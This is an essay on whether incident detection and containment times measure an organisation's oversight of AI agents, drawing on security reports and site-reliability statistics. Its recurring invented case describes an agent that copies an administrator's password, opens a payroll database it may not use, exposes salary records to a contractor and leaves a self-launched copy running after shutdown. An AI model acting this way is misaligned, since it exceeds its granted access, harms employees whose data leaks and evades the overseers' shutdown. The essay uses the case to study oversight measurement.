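# Whether detection and containment speed measures how well organisations oversee AI agents

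## What detection and containment times measure

Time to detect and time to contain describe how an organisation handled a computer security incident. Time to detect runs from the start of the incident until someone notices it. Time to contain runs from then until the harm can no longer continue. Security teams average these figures over a quarter or a year and report them to managers. The measures were first used for human intruders breaking into networks, but organisations have begun to apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own and sometimes do things nobody authorised. People disagree about whether a short time means that an organisation oversees its agents well, partly because organisations use the same name for different intervals.

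### Start, detection and containment

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes between events, adverse events and incidents. An event is any observable occurrence on a computing system, such as a login, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or violates law or security policy, so an odd log entry isn't always an incident. Under this definition, an incident doesn't need an attacker. An agent that opens a database without permission has violated a policy, whatever led it to do so.

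Three moments matter. The start is when the harmful or unauthorised activity begins. Detection is when someone or something responsible recognises the incident. "Something" allows for a program, provided the program has the job of acting on what it finds: a monitor that suspends an agent by itself would count, while one that adds a line to a queue nobody reads would not. Containment is when the harmful activity can no longer continue, which may be long before anyone has repaired the damage. The measures follow from these:

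- Time to detect is the time from start to detection.
- Dwell time is the same interval when the incident is an intrusion, that is, how long the intruder was inside before anyone noticed.
- Time to contain is the time from detection to containment.

An invented case shows how much hangs on the choice of moments. A freight company runs an agent that matches supplier invoices to deliveries.

- 2 March: the agent comes across an administrator's password in a shared folder and copies it into its working notes.
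- 4 March: it uses the password to enter the payroll database, which it has no permission to open.
- 9 March: it puts salary records into a spreadsheet that an outside contractor can read.
- 11 March: an automated monitor raises an alert. Nobody opens it.
- 16 March: an analyst reads the alert, goes through the logs and understands what has happened.
- 17 March: the analyst tells the payroll manager and shuts the agent down. A second copy, which the agent had launched to share the work, keeps running.
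- 19 March: the analyst finds the copy, shuts it down, changes the password and closes the contractor's access.
- 30 March: the company finishes checking and correcting the payroll records.

Taking the unauthorised entry on 4 March as the start, and the analyst's recognition on 16 March as detection, the time to detect is 12 days. The time to contain is 3 days. But someone could defend other choices, and the time to detect moves with them:

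| Start of the incident | Detection on 11 March (alert) | Detection on 16 March (analyst) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, password copied | 9 days | 14 days |
| 4 March, database entered | 7 days | 12 days |
| 9 March, records exposed | 2 days | 7 days |

The same incident took either two or fourteen days to detect, but the company watched its agent equally well in both cases.

The security industry has not settled these choices. VERIS, a shared format for recording security incidents, has separate entries for the first malicious action and for the initial compromise, when the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some information was first harmed. Its *Response* section recommends the initial compromise as the main date, but acknowledges that organisations date incidents in many different ways. Even with an agreed definition, the start can be hard to find. Rapid7's *What Is Mean Time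 to Detect (MTTD)?* points out that the first visible sign may come minutes or hours after the compromise, so investigators often have to reconstruct the start from logs, which they can't do if the logs are missing. It also lists confusing the time of an alert with the time of detection as a common mistake. The two columns above differ in which of these times they use.

Definitions of "dwell time" use at least three end points. Most current ones end it at detection, which gives 12 days for the freight company. Mandiant's *Using Metrics to Mature Incident Response Capabilities* (2014), a white paper from a firm that investigates breaches, ended it when the team had notified the people affected, which would give 13 days. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ends it when the organisation has detected and removed the intruder, which would give 15 days.

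Containment time is defined even less consistently. VERIS counts it from the initial compromise rather than from detection, so the company's 3 days become 15. Mandiant's white paper counts it from when responders collect data from the affected machines, and lets each organisation choose whether it ends when the threat can no longer spread or when everything is back to normal. If the freight company's analyst collected that data on 16 March, the second option gives 14 days. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) treats recovery separately and notes that it can continue after containment. Separating the two seems the better practice, because otherwise a slow payroll audit looks like a slow response.

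Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the European Commission's reporting template for serious AI incidents asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them. The end date could be the day someone fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day someone remedied the harm.

### Mean and median

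Each incident gives one number, and organisations usually reduce a year's numbers to a mean or a median. The mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value when they are put in order.

If five incidents go undetected for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 190 days, the mean detection time is 40 days and the median is 3. None of the incidents took close to 40 days, and a manager who sees only the median would not know that one lasted about half a year. The two figures are also sensitive to different improvements. If the company catches the longest incident after 90 days instead of 190, the mean halves to 20 and the median stays at 3. Catching the middle incident one day sooner lowers the median by a third, to 2, but reduces the mean only to 39.8.

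Detection times tend to look like this list, with many short values and a few very long ones, so the choice between median and mean matters a good deal. The best-known annual reports choose differently. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time for the intrusions its consultants investigated. IBM's report gives means, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a news article about the next edition, also describes a mean. The two reports' headline numbers are therefore not directly comparable, even if the incidents were alike.

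IBM adds its mean time to identify a breach to its mean time to contain one and gets the mean total duration. This works for means but not, in general, for medians. Suppose three incidents took 1, 2 and 9 days to detect and then 9, 1 and 2 days to contain. Both medians are 2 days, so their sum is 4 days. But the incidents lasted 10, 3 and 11 days in total, so the median duration is 10 days.

### What overseeing an AI agent involves

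An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human input between steps. It usually contains a language model, which produces text, and software that finds requests to use tools in that text. The software carries out these requests, such as running a command, searching files or sending an email, and feeds the results back so that the model can produce the next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something interrupts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement with more than a hundred contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person relies on it, but an agent may have already deleted files by the time anyone reads its output.

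Overseeing an agent starts with records of its actions. The Singapore document's companion report on agents calls for tamper-protected logs of inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It makes the agent's developer responsible for building the logging, while the organisation that deploys the agent must configure it and set up alerts. An ordinary company's time to detect may therefore depend on what its supplier decided to record.

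Automated monitors read those records or watch the agent directly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI providers use fast classifiers to screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower and more expensive checks to examine whatever the classifiers flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs to find failures that the fast checks missed. Detection can take seconds or weeks, depending largely on which layer catches the incident. This makes detection times hard to compare with ordinary security figures. *AIR* (2026), which presents a system for handling incidents inside an agent's run, reports how long its checks take at each step and cautions that these timings are not directly comparable with dwell times for whole breaches.

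Human reviewers can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent while it works, or review a batch of its actions later. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that retrospective review, real-time intervention and continuous monitoring of the system may all be necessary. Reviewing finished output is the traditional core of the reviewer's job, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), but for agents it is probably not enough. Output review misses some kinds of error, and testing in advance can't cover every sequence of actions open to a system built to be flexible (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026), so some of the checking has to happen while the agent runs.

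None of this helps much without the power to stop the agent by pausing it, withdrawing its passwords or shutting it down. An automatic kill switch, which shuts a system down when a specified event occurs, works only if someone can specify the event beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that this will often be possible for agents in novel situations. If an agent asks a person only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

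The same elements appear in advice to ordinary businesses. The consultancy Deloitte says mature governance of agents includes clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and an audit trail of the full chain of actions.

### The four parts of oversight capability

Oversight capability is an organisation's ability to use records, monitors, reviewers and an off switch to do four things: find harmful or unauthorised agent behaviour, find it soon, stop it, and keep it from recurring.

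- Coverage is the share of all incidents that the organisation ever detects. If agents cause 20 incidents in a year and the organisation finds 15, coverage is 75%. In practice nobody knows the 20.
- Speed of detection is how soon the organisation recognises the incidents it does find.
- Stopping is whether it can end the harmful activity, and how completely.
- Preventing recurrence is whether it removes the cause, so that the same thing doesn't happen again next month.

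Other writers divide the subject in similar ways. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for evaluations of oversight to measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, the mental load on the people involved and how well things recover. Nelson and colleagues treat detection, response and recovery as separate functions, and expect the lessons from each incident to inform prevention. Sidhu and colleagues list a short mean time to detect and a low likelihood of undetected incidents as separate goals for monitoring AI systems.

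They are right to separate them. A time to detect measures only the speed of detection, not anything else on the list, and it covers only the incidents that somebody found. An organisation that notices one incident in ten, each within an hour, can truthfully report a time to detect of one hour. Judging all incidents by the ones that were found is known as survivorship bias. A reader also can't tell from the figure whether the analyst could shut down both copies of the agent or only the first.

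Mean time to detect can improve when a failure recurs. Suppose the freight company changes the stolen password but keeps leaving passwords in shared folders, and in April another agent does what the first one did. The analyst now knows what to look for and spots it in 2 days. If the company counts the repeat as a new incident, its mean time to detect falls from 12 days to 7, although it has failed to prevent a recurrence. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many among the field's open problems.

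Views differ on how much detection and containment times show about oversight as a whole. One view is that fast detection and containment are evidence of real oversight capability, because an organisation can hardly be quick without working records, monitors and people who respond. Sceptics answer that the figures are weak evidence, because they leave out every incident nobody found and an organisation can improve them without overseeing its agents any better. A third view is that speed becomes informative when the people measuring it already know when the incident began, as they do when they stage a harmless one themselves to see who notices.

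## The view that faster detection shows better oversight

The usual argument for judging an organisation by its speed is that faster detection and response reduce harm. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Incident Response and the Need for Speed* (2021), the security vendor Vectra AI argues that an organisation can't control who attacks it, when, or how skilfully, but only how quickly it detects the attack and responds. "The less time an attacker has access to resources, the less likely the damage", Vectra writes, and it recommends dwell time as a way to calculate "the effectiveness of a security strategy and overall posture".

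After the first infection, attackers tend to gain more privileges and spread across the network before they steal or destroy data, so a team that catches them early prevents most of the damage. The freight company's agent followed a similar path. It entered the payroll database on 4 March and exposed salary records on 9 March. An analyst who noticed on 5 March could have prevented the exposure. By 16 March the contractor had been able to read the records for a week.

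Slow detection also leads to lost evidence. Scott Runnells, a technical director at Mandiant, explained in SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* that the longer attackers go undetected, the more critical records drop out of the data his investigators can analyse. In an extreme case from Mandiant's 2026 report, intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average, while the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. The victims often couldn't tell how the attackers had got in, so they couldn't be sure they had closed that route. Early detection therefore helps prevent repeat intrusions as well as limit damage.

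An organisation is also unlikely to detect and contain many incidents quickly by luck, since a fault anywhere in the chain of logs, monitors and people adds to the total time. Vectra suggests finding the fault by splitting the total into the time until an alert, the time until an analyst takes the alert seriously, and the time to respond. At the freight company, the monitor took 7 days to raise an alert after the agent entered the database, and then nobody read the alert for another 5. The 5-day delay came from the alert queue and is probably much easier to fix than the monitor's 7-day delay.

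Speed also has practical advantages that coverage lacks. A team needs only a few dates per incident to calculate it, any director understands "we noticed after 12 days", and published benchmarks allow comparison with other organisations.

The damage done so far in a single incident can only grow, so noticing sooner is never worse. But different incidents do damage at very different rates. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can do enormous damage in a few days, while a spy may read email for months without breaking anything. That is why SecurityWeek concluded that dwell time has no consistent correlation with the effect of a breach. An agent can delete a live database in less time than an analyst needs to open an alert. The harm argument is therefore a good reason to want any given kind of incident found sooner, but a much weaker reason to rank two organisations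 by their average detection times, unless their incidents were alike.

### What delay costs

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study is the best-known attempt to estimate the financial cost of delay. In the latest edition, breaches that lasted less than 200 days from start to containment cost $4.32 million on average and longer ones cost $5.65 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). SecureWorld reported that the mean breach took 183 days to identify and another 64 to contain. The total of 247 days was up from 241 the year before, the first rise since the total peaked at 287 in the 2021 edition.

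IBM (2026) presents the link between time and cost as more or less direct. Suja Viswesan, a vice president at the company, said that when organisations leave a long gap between discovery and remediation, "that imbalance shows up directly in breach costs".

The figures come from 3,558 interviews that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted at 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products that the findings favour, sponsored the work and analysed and published the results. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* describes the costing method. Researchers divide the cost of a breach into four activities: detection and escalation, notification, the response afterwards, and lost business. Interviewees mark each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact sum, and the researchers extrapolate from these marks. They leave out very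 small and very large breaches.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample isn't random, so margins of error don't apply to it, and they believe it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. They also recruit different organisations each year, so a change of six days between editions could simply reflect who took part.

None of this makes the gap of $1.33 million unreal, but it doesn't show that delay caused it. SecureWorld goes too far in describing the cheap and expensive breaches as the same kind of breach in the same industries, so that the difference is "almost entirely how fast the organization found and closed the gap". The comparison sorts breaches by duration and nothing else, and the 2025 edition shows that the kind of breach affects both duration and cost:

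| Kind of breach (2025 edition) | Mean time to identify and contain | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | 260 days | $4.92 million |
| Insider error | 213 days | $3.62 million |
| Data spread over several environments | 276 days | $5.05 million |
| Data on the organisation's own premises | 217 days | $4.01 million |

A malicious insider hides the theft, which makes the breach slow to find, and knows which data is worth taking, which makes it expensive. The breach might have been expensive even if somebody had found it within a month.

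The organisations also differ in their security. One that encrypts its data and restricts access to it will lose less to a thief, and will probably also have better logs. ComplexDiscovery makes a similar point about automated security tools. Organisations that used them extensively resolved breaches in 215 days, against 280 for those that used none, but organisations with mature security programmes may both buy such tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons.

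Part of the link may also come from how costs are counted. "Detection and escalation" includes forensic work, audits and crisis management, so a long investigation costs more even if the intruder took nothing after the first day.

IBM's past reports show how loosely the duration and cost of breaches can be connected. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the mean duration fell from 277 days to 258, while the mean cost rose from $4.45 million to $4.88 million. In the 2026 edition, duration rose by 2.5% and cost by 12%. Something other than duration must have a large effect on cost. It still seems likely that delay makes most breaches worse, because of the way intrusions unfold, but IBM's figures don't show how much a company would save by noticing a breach a month sooner.

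### Mandiant's falling median

If organisations have invested heavily in monitoring and speed reflects capability, detection times should have fallen. They have fallen sharply in Mandiant's annual *M-Trends* reports. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021) gives the medians for 2011, 2019 and 2020, and its article on the next *M-Trends* edition gives those for 2014, 2018 and 2021. The 2015 figure comes from a news article copied at Fixed Intel, those for 2022 to 2024 from Mandiant (2025), and the last from Mandiant's 2026 report.

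| Year | Global median dwell time |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days |
| 2014 | 205 days |
| 2015 | 146 days |
| 2018 | 78 days |
| 2019 | 56 days |
| 2020 | 24 days |
| 2021 | 21 days |
| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

The years aren't all calendar years. "2020" ended in September 2020, and "2021" covers the fifteen months after that.

These numbers describe the targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated, not breaches in general. The investigations took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. A company is unlikely to call Mandiant about an intrusion that its own staff shut down within the hour, and it can't call about one that nobody detected. Mandiant's mix of clients may also have changed a lot since 2011.

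People who work closely with the data have read the fall in median dwell time as progress. When the median reached 21 days, Google Cloud (2022) said organisations were detecting attacks faster. The year before, Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* listed better detection, new policies and higher security budgets among the possible reasons for the fall, along with the rise of ransomware.

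IBM's study doesn't show the same improvement. Its mean time to identify a breach rose from 197 days in the 2018 edition to 212 in the 2021 edition, roughly the period in which Mandiant's median fell from 78 days to 21. The two studies use different samples, and a few very long cases can keep a mean high while the median drops. In 2021, 8% of Mandiant's investigations still involved dwell times of more than a year and a half.

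Detection times in 2025 varied widely with the kind of case. The median was 9 days when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider notified it, according to a news article reposted on longform.social. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Those workers are perhaps the closest match in the data to a misbehaving AI agent, because the organisation gave them their access and most of what they do looks like ordinary work. If agents are similarly hard to detect, the overall median of 14 days is far too optimistic a benchmark.

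### How the mix of attacks moves the median

Ransomware attackers want the victim to know about them because they need to demand payment. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time, and the victim found out unaided 41% of the time. Across all cases, the attacker told the victim 14% of the time. When the attacker tells the victim, the attacker decides when the dwell time ends. The median dwell time for such cases was 5 days in 2024, according to *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025).

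A year with more ransomware will have a shorter median dwell time even if no defender has improved. In 2020, for example, ransomware rose from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's cases, and the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. The median that year was 5 days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. Mandiant called the surge in ransomware a "major factor" in the fall.

In the Americas, where more than 27% of cases involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17. It rose from 54 to 76 days in Asia and the Pacific, where ransomware cases declined, and from 54 to 66 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The global median still more than halved that year, presumably because most of the cases came from the Americas.

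Mandiant's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much ransomware contributed to the fall in the median. In 2020, 78% of ransomware cases lasted 30 days or less. For half of all cases to have lasted 24 days or less, about 41% of non-ransomware cases must have done so, and half of all non-ransomware cases lasted 45 days or less. If ransomware had stayed at its 2019 share of 14% and nothing else had changed, the overall median would have been the point by which victims had detected about 45% of non-ransomware cases. That is around 35 days if detections were spread evenly between day 24 and day 45. The extra ransomware therefore explains about 11 of the 32 days by which the median fell, which is a lot but leaves most of the fall unexplained. Better detection could explain the rest, but so could faster ransomware or a change among the other kinds of attack.

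The long decline is harder to attribute to ransomware. The 2021 figure excluding ransomware was 36 days, according to Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises*, less than a tenth of the 2011 median for all cases. Even espionage intrusions in 2025, at 122 days, lasted less than a third as long as the typical intrusion in 2011. Unless Mandiant's clients changed drastically, some of the decline is surely real improvement.

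Attackers don't always announce a breach early. In IBM's 2025 report, breaches disclosed by the attacker lasted more than 250 days on average, compared with 224 days for those found by the organisation's own security team. Perhaps many of those attackers spent months stealing data before they asked for money. Announcements can therefore shorten or lengthen the average duration, depending on which attackers are in the sample.

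How quickly a company detects an AI agent's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Customers complain within minutes if an agent deletes a live database, but probably nobody complains if it copies a password into its notes. A company whose agents start deleting more databases will therefore report a shorter median time to detect, because more of its incidents are ones that customers notice quickly.

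### When two signs of skill point in opposite directions

A low dwell time is supposedly a sign of a capable organisation, as is detecting intrusions internally rather than learning of them from the police, a supplier or a ransom note. If both reflect the same skill, they should usually improve together. But in 2025 the share of Mandiant's cases that organisations detected internally rose from 43% to 52%, while the median dwell time lengthened from 11 days to 14.

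Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, wrote that organisations "are improving their internal visibility" and attributed the longer dwell time to attackers' growing sophistication, particularly at evading defences. Both claims may well be right. Espionage groups, which stay hidden for longer, rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed, while financially motivated ones fell from 55% to 41%. But if changes in the attackers can lengthen the median dwell time despite better defence, they can also shorten it when defence hasn't improved, so the earlier falls are weaker evidence of defenders' skill than they seemed.

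The details are odder than the headline. Between 2024 and 2025 the median for internally detected cases fell from 10 days to 9, and the median for cases that outsiders reported fell from 26 to 25. If Mandiant sorted its cases the same way in both years, both groups got faster and the whole got slower. Six invented cases a year are enough to reproduce this:

| | Found internally | Reported by outsiders | Median of all six |
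|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8, **10**, 12 days | 9, **26**, 40 days | 11 days |
| Second year | 8, **9**, 15 days | 13, **25**, 40 days | 14 days |

The bold numbers are the group medians, and both fall by a day. But the slowest internal case and the fastest outside one both became longer, which affects only the combined median. The real data seem to have shifted similarly. Mandiant reports slightly fewer intrusions that victims discovered within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months.

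A similar mismatch appeared in 2021, when the overall median fell from 24 days to 21 while the median for internally detected cases rose from 12 to 18. IBM's 2025 edition also has one for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. Organisations' own security teams found 57% of breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 50% of all breaches, yet shadow AI breaches took 247 days to identify and contain, six more than average.

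Good oversight sometimes makes a company's detection record look slower. A company that searches its neglected equipment and finds a spy who has been there for a year has done something impressive, but it has also added a 365-day case to its record, where a less careful company would have recorded nothing.

### Reporting speed by attack type and detection source

People who defend speed as a measure can sensibly answer most of these objections by no longer relying on a single number. Ransomware can be reported separately if it distorts the median, and so can the cases in which the organisation noticed first if attackers' announcements distort it. Steven Stone of Mandiant had already noted in 2022 that faster detection of ransomware might only mean that the attackers had set off their payload.

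Splitting the figures by attack type can strengthen the case for speed, because the overall median can understate an improvement. Between 2020 and 2021 the overall median fell from 24 days to 21, but the median for attacks other than ransomware fell from 45 days to 36.

Splitting by detection source is trickier, because who notices an incident first depends partly on how good the organisation is. Suppose a company finds three incidents itself, after 2, 3 and 4 days, and outsiders report three more to it after 40, 60 and 80 days. The company then improves its logs. If the same six incidents happened again, it would find the 40-day one itself, after 30 days. The median would rise from 3 days to 3.5 for incidents the company finds itself, and from 60 to 70 for those outsiders report, even though no incident took longer to detect and one took ten days less. The overall median, which would fall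 from 22 days to 17, reflects the improvement better in this case.

Attack type is less affected by this problem, since espionage is still espionage however soon someone detects it. It is probably sounder to report detection times separately for each type of incident, along with the share that the organisation found itself. For AI agents, the types might be destroyed data, leaked data and unauthorised access. A falling detection time within one type would be decent evidence that the organisation had become quicker at finding that kind of incident.

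Dividing incidents by type and detection source works well only when there are many of them. Mandiant investigates enough incidents in a year to have sufficient cases in each group, and a large AI developer might be able to do the same with its agents. The freight company has about a dozen incidents a year, so dividing them among three types and three possible detection sources would leave one or two in each group, too few for a meaningful median.

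## The view that speed figures say little about capability

Much of the case against average times comes from engineers who keep online services running. They have long reported the mean time to resolve an outage, or MTTR, measured from the start of the outage until the service works again. John Allspaw, a well-known engineer in the field, praised the measure in *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. In 2017 he added a correction at the top saying that taking the mean of these times "makes absolutely no sense, whatsoever", because incidents aren't comparable in that way.

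A keynote speaker still brought up the measure at a 2026 conference for these engineers, which annoyed the guests in Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast episode recorded there. Byrum said that Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, had "killed it, and yet the zombie rises again".

Sceptics argue that a year's average speed is mostly due to chance, and that even a perfectly precise average would depend as much on the incidents as on the people who dealt with them.

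### Davidovič's simulation

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Davidovič asked whether a company would see the benefit in its MTTR if it bought a product that shortened its outages. Courtney Nash, who runs a database of software failures, described Davidovič's method in *Rethinking Reliability* (2022). Davidovič collected outage durations from Google and from other companies' public status pages, and randomly split a couple of hundred at a time into two halves. He shortened the outages in one half, as if that half had the product, and compared the two means. He repeated this many times with different random splits.

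The slides for Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) give the size of the data for three unnamed companies. *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, an article from the software vendor FireHydrant, quotes the results.

| Company | Incidents in the data | Incidents in 2019 | Runs in which the mean got longer | Runs in which the mean fell by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 173 | 38% | 49% |
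| B | 350 | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 609 | 20% | 64% |

At Company B, MTTR rose in 40% of the runs even though the product always worked. It would have risen in about half of them if the product had done nothing, so MTTR was only slightly better than chance at showing that the product worked.

Nash and her colleagues repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the mean duration increased about a third of the time. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, a later talk, she described the imaginary product as taking 10% off the duration of every incident. The results came close to that figure for only one company, which had thousands of incidents, and even there the mean sometimes increased. A larger sample would require more outages, which no company wants.

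A tenth is a small gain, though, and a larger one would be easier to see. How much easier depends on how widely the durations vary.

### Why a few long incidents dominate the mean

Nash's database, the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), collects public accounts of software failures, from social media posts to full investigations. By the 2022 edition of its report, Verica, the company that set it up, had gathered nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies. Every company Nash examined had many short incidents and a long tail of slow ones. The video company Wistia had an alarming average incident duration one quarter because of a 116-hour incident in which, by Nash's account, staff were updating some logs and weren't very worried.

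Incidents at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, follow the same pattern. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, plotted 591 of the company's 2025 incidents in *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (Surfing Complexity, 2025). Most were brief, but one lasted about 18 days. He excluded billing problems, one of which lasted 223 days.

Hochstein plotted response times on a control chart, a manufacturing tool that marks the range within which a stable process should stay. Several incidents fell far above the upper limit, and he concluded that response times are fundamentally unpredictable and that a metric like MTTR "will forever be useless". That conclusion is too strong, because the usual limits suit data that spread fairly evenly around the mean, and a stable process with a long tail would also cross them regularly. His chart is good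 evidence that response times have a long tail, but it doesn't show that they contain no information.

The lognormal distribution is a standard model for data of this kind. In it, the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve, with a spread set by the parameter sigma. With a sigma of 1.5, about two-thirds of incidents last between 0.22 and 4.5 times the median. The mean is about three times the median, and the longest tenth of incidents account for 59% of the total time.

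The standard deviation, as a multiple of the mean, is:

√(e^(sigma²) − 1) = √(e^2.25 − 1) ≈ 2.9

The standard error is how much a sample's mean typically differs from the true mean, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 12 incidents a year and a standard deviation 2.9 times the mean, the standard error is 2.9 ÷ √12 ≈ 0.84, or 84% of the mean.

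Suppose the freight company's true mean detection time, the average it would approach over thousands of incidents, is 12 days. The mean it reports for any one year will typically be off by about 10 days. The company then buys better monitoring that halves every detection time, which lowers the true mean to 6 days. That 6-day gain is smaller than the typical error, and the company still has roughly a one-in-five chance of reporting a longer mean than the year before. A company that changes nothing has the same chance of reporting that its mean has at least halved.

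The company would need about 170 incidents a year for the expected fall to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a change seriously. It would need about 6,000 for a 10% improvement to meet the same minimum. This fits Nash's finding that only a company with thousands of incidents came close.

A sigma of 1.5 is plausible. Mandiant's median dwell time in 2021 was 21 days, and 8% of its cases lasted more than a year and a half. A lognormal distribution that fits both facts has a sigma of about 2.3. Those cases came from many organisations and kinds of attack, so a single company's times would probably vary less, but they could easily vary as much as in the example.

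Hochstein showed how convincing false trends can look in Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024). He generated 25 imaginary incidents a month from one unchanging distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average began below 5 minutes, jumped to about 12 in the third month, improved steadily until the eighth and got much worse in the twelfth. A manager could have found an explanation for each change, although all of them were due to chance. His distribution has a much heavier tail than the lognormal one above, and he offered no evidence there that real outages follow it, so real averages may swing less. But even with the lognormal distribution, the averages vary enough to mislead a company with a dozen incidents.

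Very large differences in detection speed usually show up in the figures. If the freight company cut every detection time to a tenth, its mean would still go up about one time in a hundred. The sceptics are right about the quarter-to-quarter changes that managers usually discuss, but wrong if they mean that nobody can distinguish a company that typically takes six months to notice an incident from one that takes six hours.

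### Duration, severity and difficulty

Longer incidents do not seem to be more severe, which removes a reason many people would have to accept a noisy measure of time. The VOID researchers looked for a correlation between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents and found none, apart from tiny effects at two companies. Cloudflare rated its longest incident of 2025 minor. The longest it rated critical that year, a global outage on 18 November, lasted about 7 hours and 40 minutes.

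Nash had heard some people predict that longer incidents would be worse or harder to resolve, and others predict that companies would resolve the worst ones quickly because everyone drops what they are doing to help. Both may be true, in which case the two effects could cancel out.

The severity ratings describe outages and came mostly from the companies' own status pages. Security incidents may well get worse with time even if outages don't, because an intruder who stays longer can usually take more.

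In Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric*, Nash applied her criticism to security teams, warning that average repair times can cause false confidence or needless worry. For these teams, a bigger problem than noise is that the time to detect an intrusion depends on how well the attacker hides and how hard the case is to understand, as well as on the defenders' skill. A short time could therefore mean a good team or an easy incident.

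A manager interviewed by Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* said his team was "great" with standard attacks such as phishing but had trouble "making sense" of new ones. The same team with the same tools would therefore have good or bad speed figures in a given year depending on which attacks it faced.

The difficulty of an organisation's incidents depends partly on luck and partly on how well it prevents them. Hochstein argues that the more reliable a system becomes, the stranger its remaining failures are, because the organisation has already dealt with the ordinary ones. Good prevention can therefore make an organisation look slower. Suppose eight of the freight company's 12 incidents are easy to spot and take 2 days each to detect, and the other four take 30 days each, for a mean of 11.3 days. The company then stops leaving passwords in shared folders,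 which prevents six of the easy incidents. The mean for the remaining six is 20.7 days, nearly double, even though the company has half as many incidents and detects each kind as quickly as before.

The difficulty of detecting an AI agent's mistakes can also change when a supplier replaces the underlying model. The new model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones. If a company improves its monitoring in the same month, its later detection times will reflect both changes, and the average alone won't show how much each contributed.

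### What security staff think of their metrics

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Half of the analysts who discussed the subject considered their centre's metrics inefficient, compared with a tenth of the managers. Those shares amount to at most four analysts and one manager, so the gap suggests that the two groups differ but does not reliably measure by how much.

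The complaints are more informative than the percentages. One analyst said the metrics don't always show a centre's true effectiveness, which is very hard to measure. Another thought counting events was a way to make a centre seem to be improving. One manager said that numbers without impact "do not necessarily tell you anything". Another said his centre only detects incidents and then waits for other teams to finish the work, which makes some of its metrics inaccurate. An analyst at an outsourced centre said the first response was fast, but the final resolution depended on the customer. In such cases, the time to contain an incident partly measures the work of other teams or the customer.

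One manager who did take times seriously set a separate target for each priority level, from 30 minutes for the most urgent attacks to 48 hours for the least urgent. His team met the targets 87% of the time. He wasn't satisfied with that and saw more automation as the solution.

These interviews record opinions. Analysts have a reason to dislike numbers their bosses use to judge them, and managers have a reason to defend numbers they chose. The researchers also recruited mainly through people they knew and referrals, and they acknowledge that a manager may have picked which analyst took part.

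In *Mismatched SOCs*, Gwavava and Morin (2025) compared metrics with a separate judgement of performance at one university's security centre, where some of the analysts are students. They interviewed the centre's leaders about their goals and turned those goals into a survey that rated each analyst on a five-point scale. They then compared the ratings with data from the centre's own tools, including each analyst's mean time to remediation, number of tickets handled and time spent on false alarms. Analysts who did well on the metrics weren't necessarily the best at furthering the leaders' goals, and vice versa.

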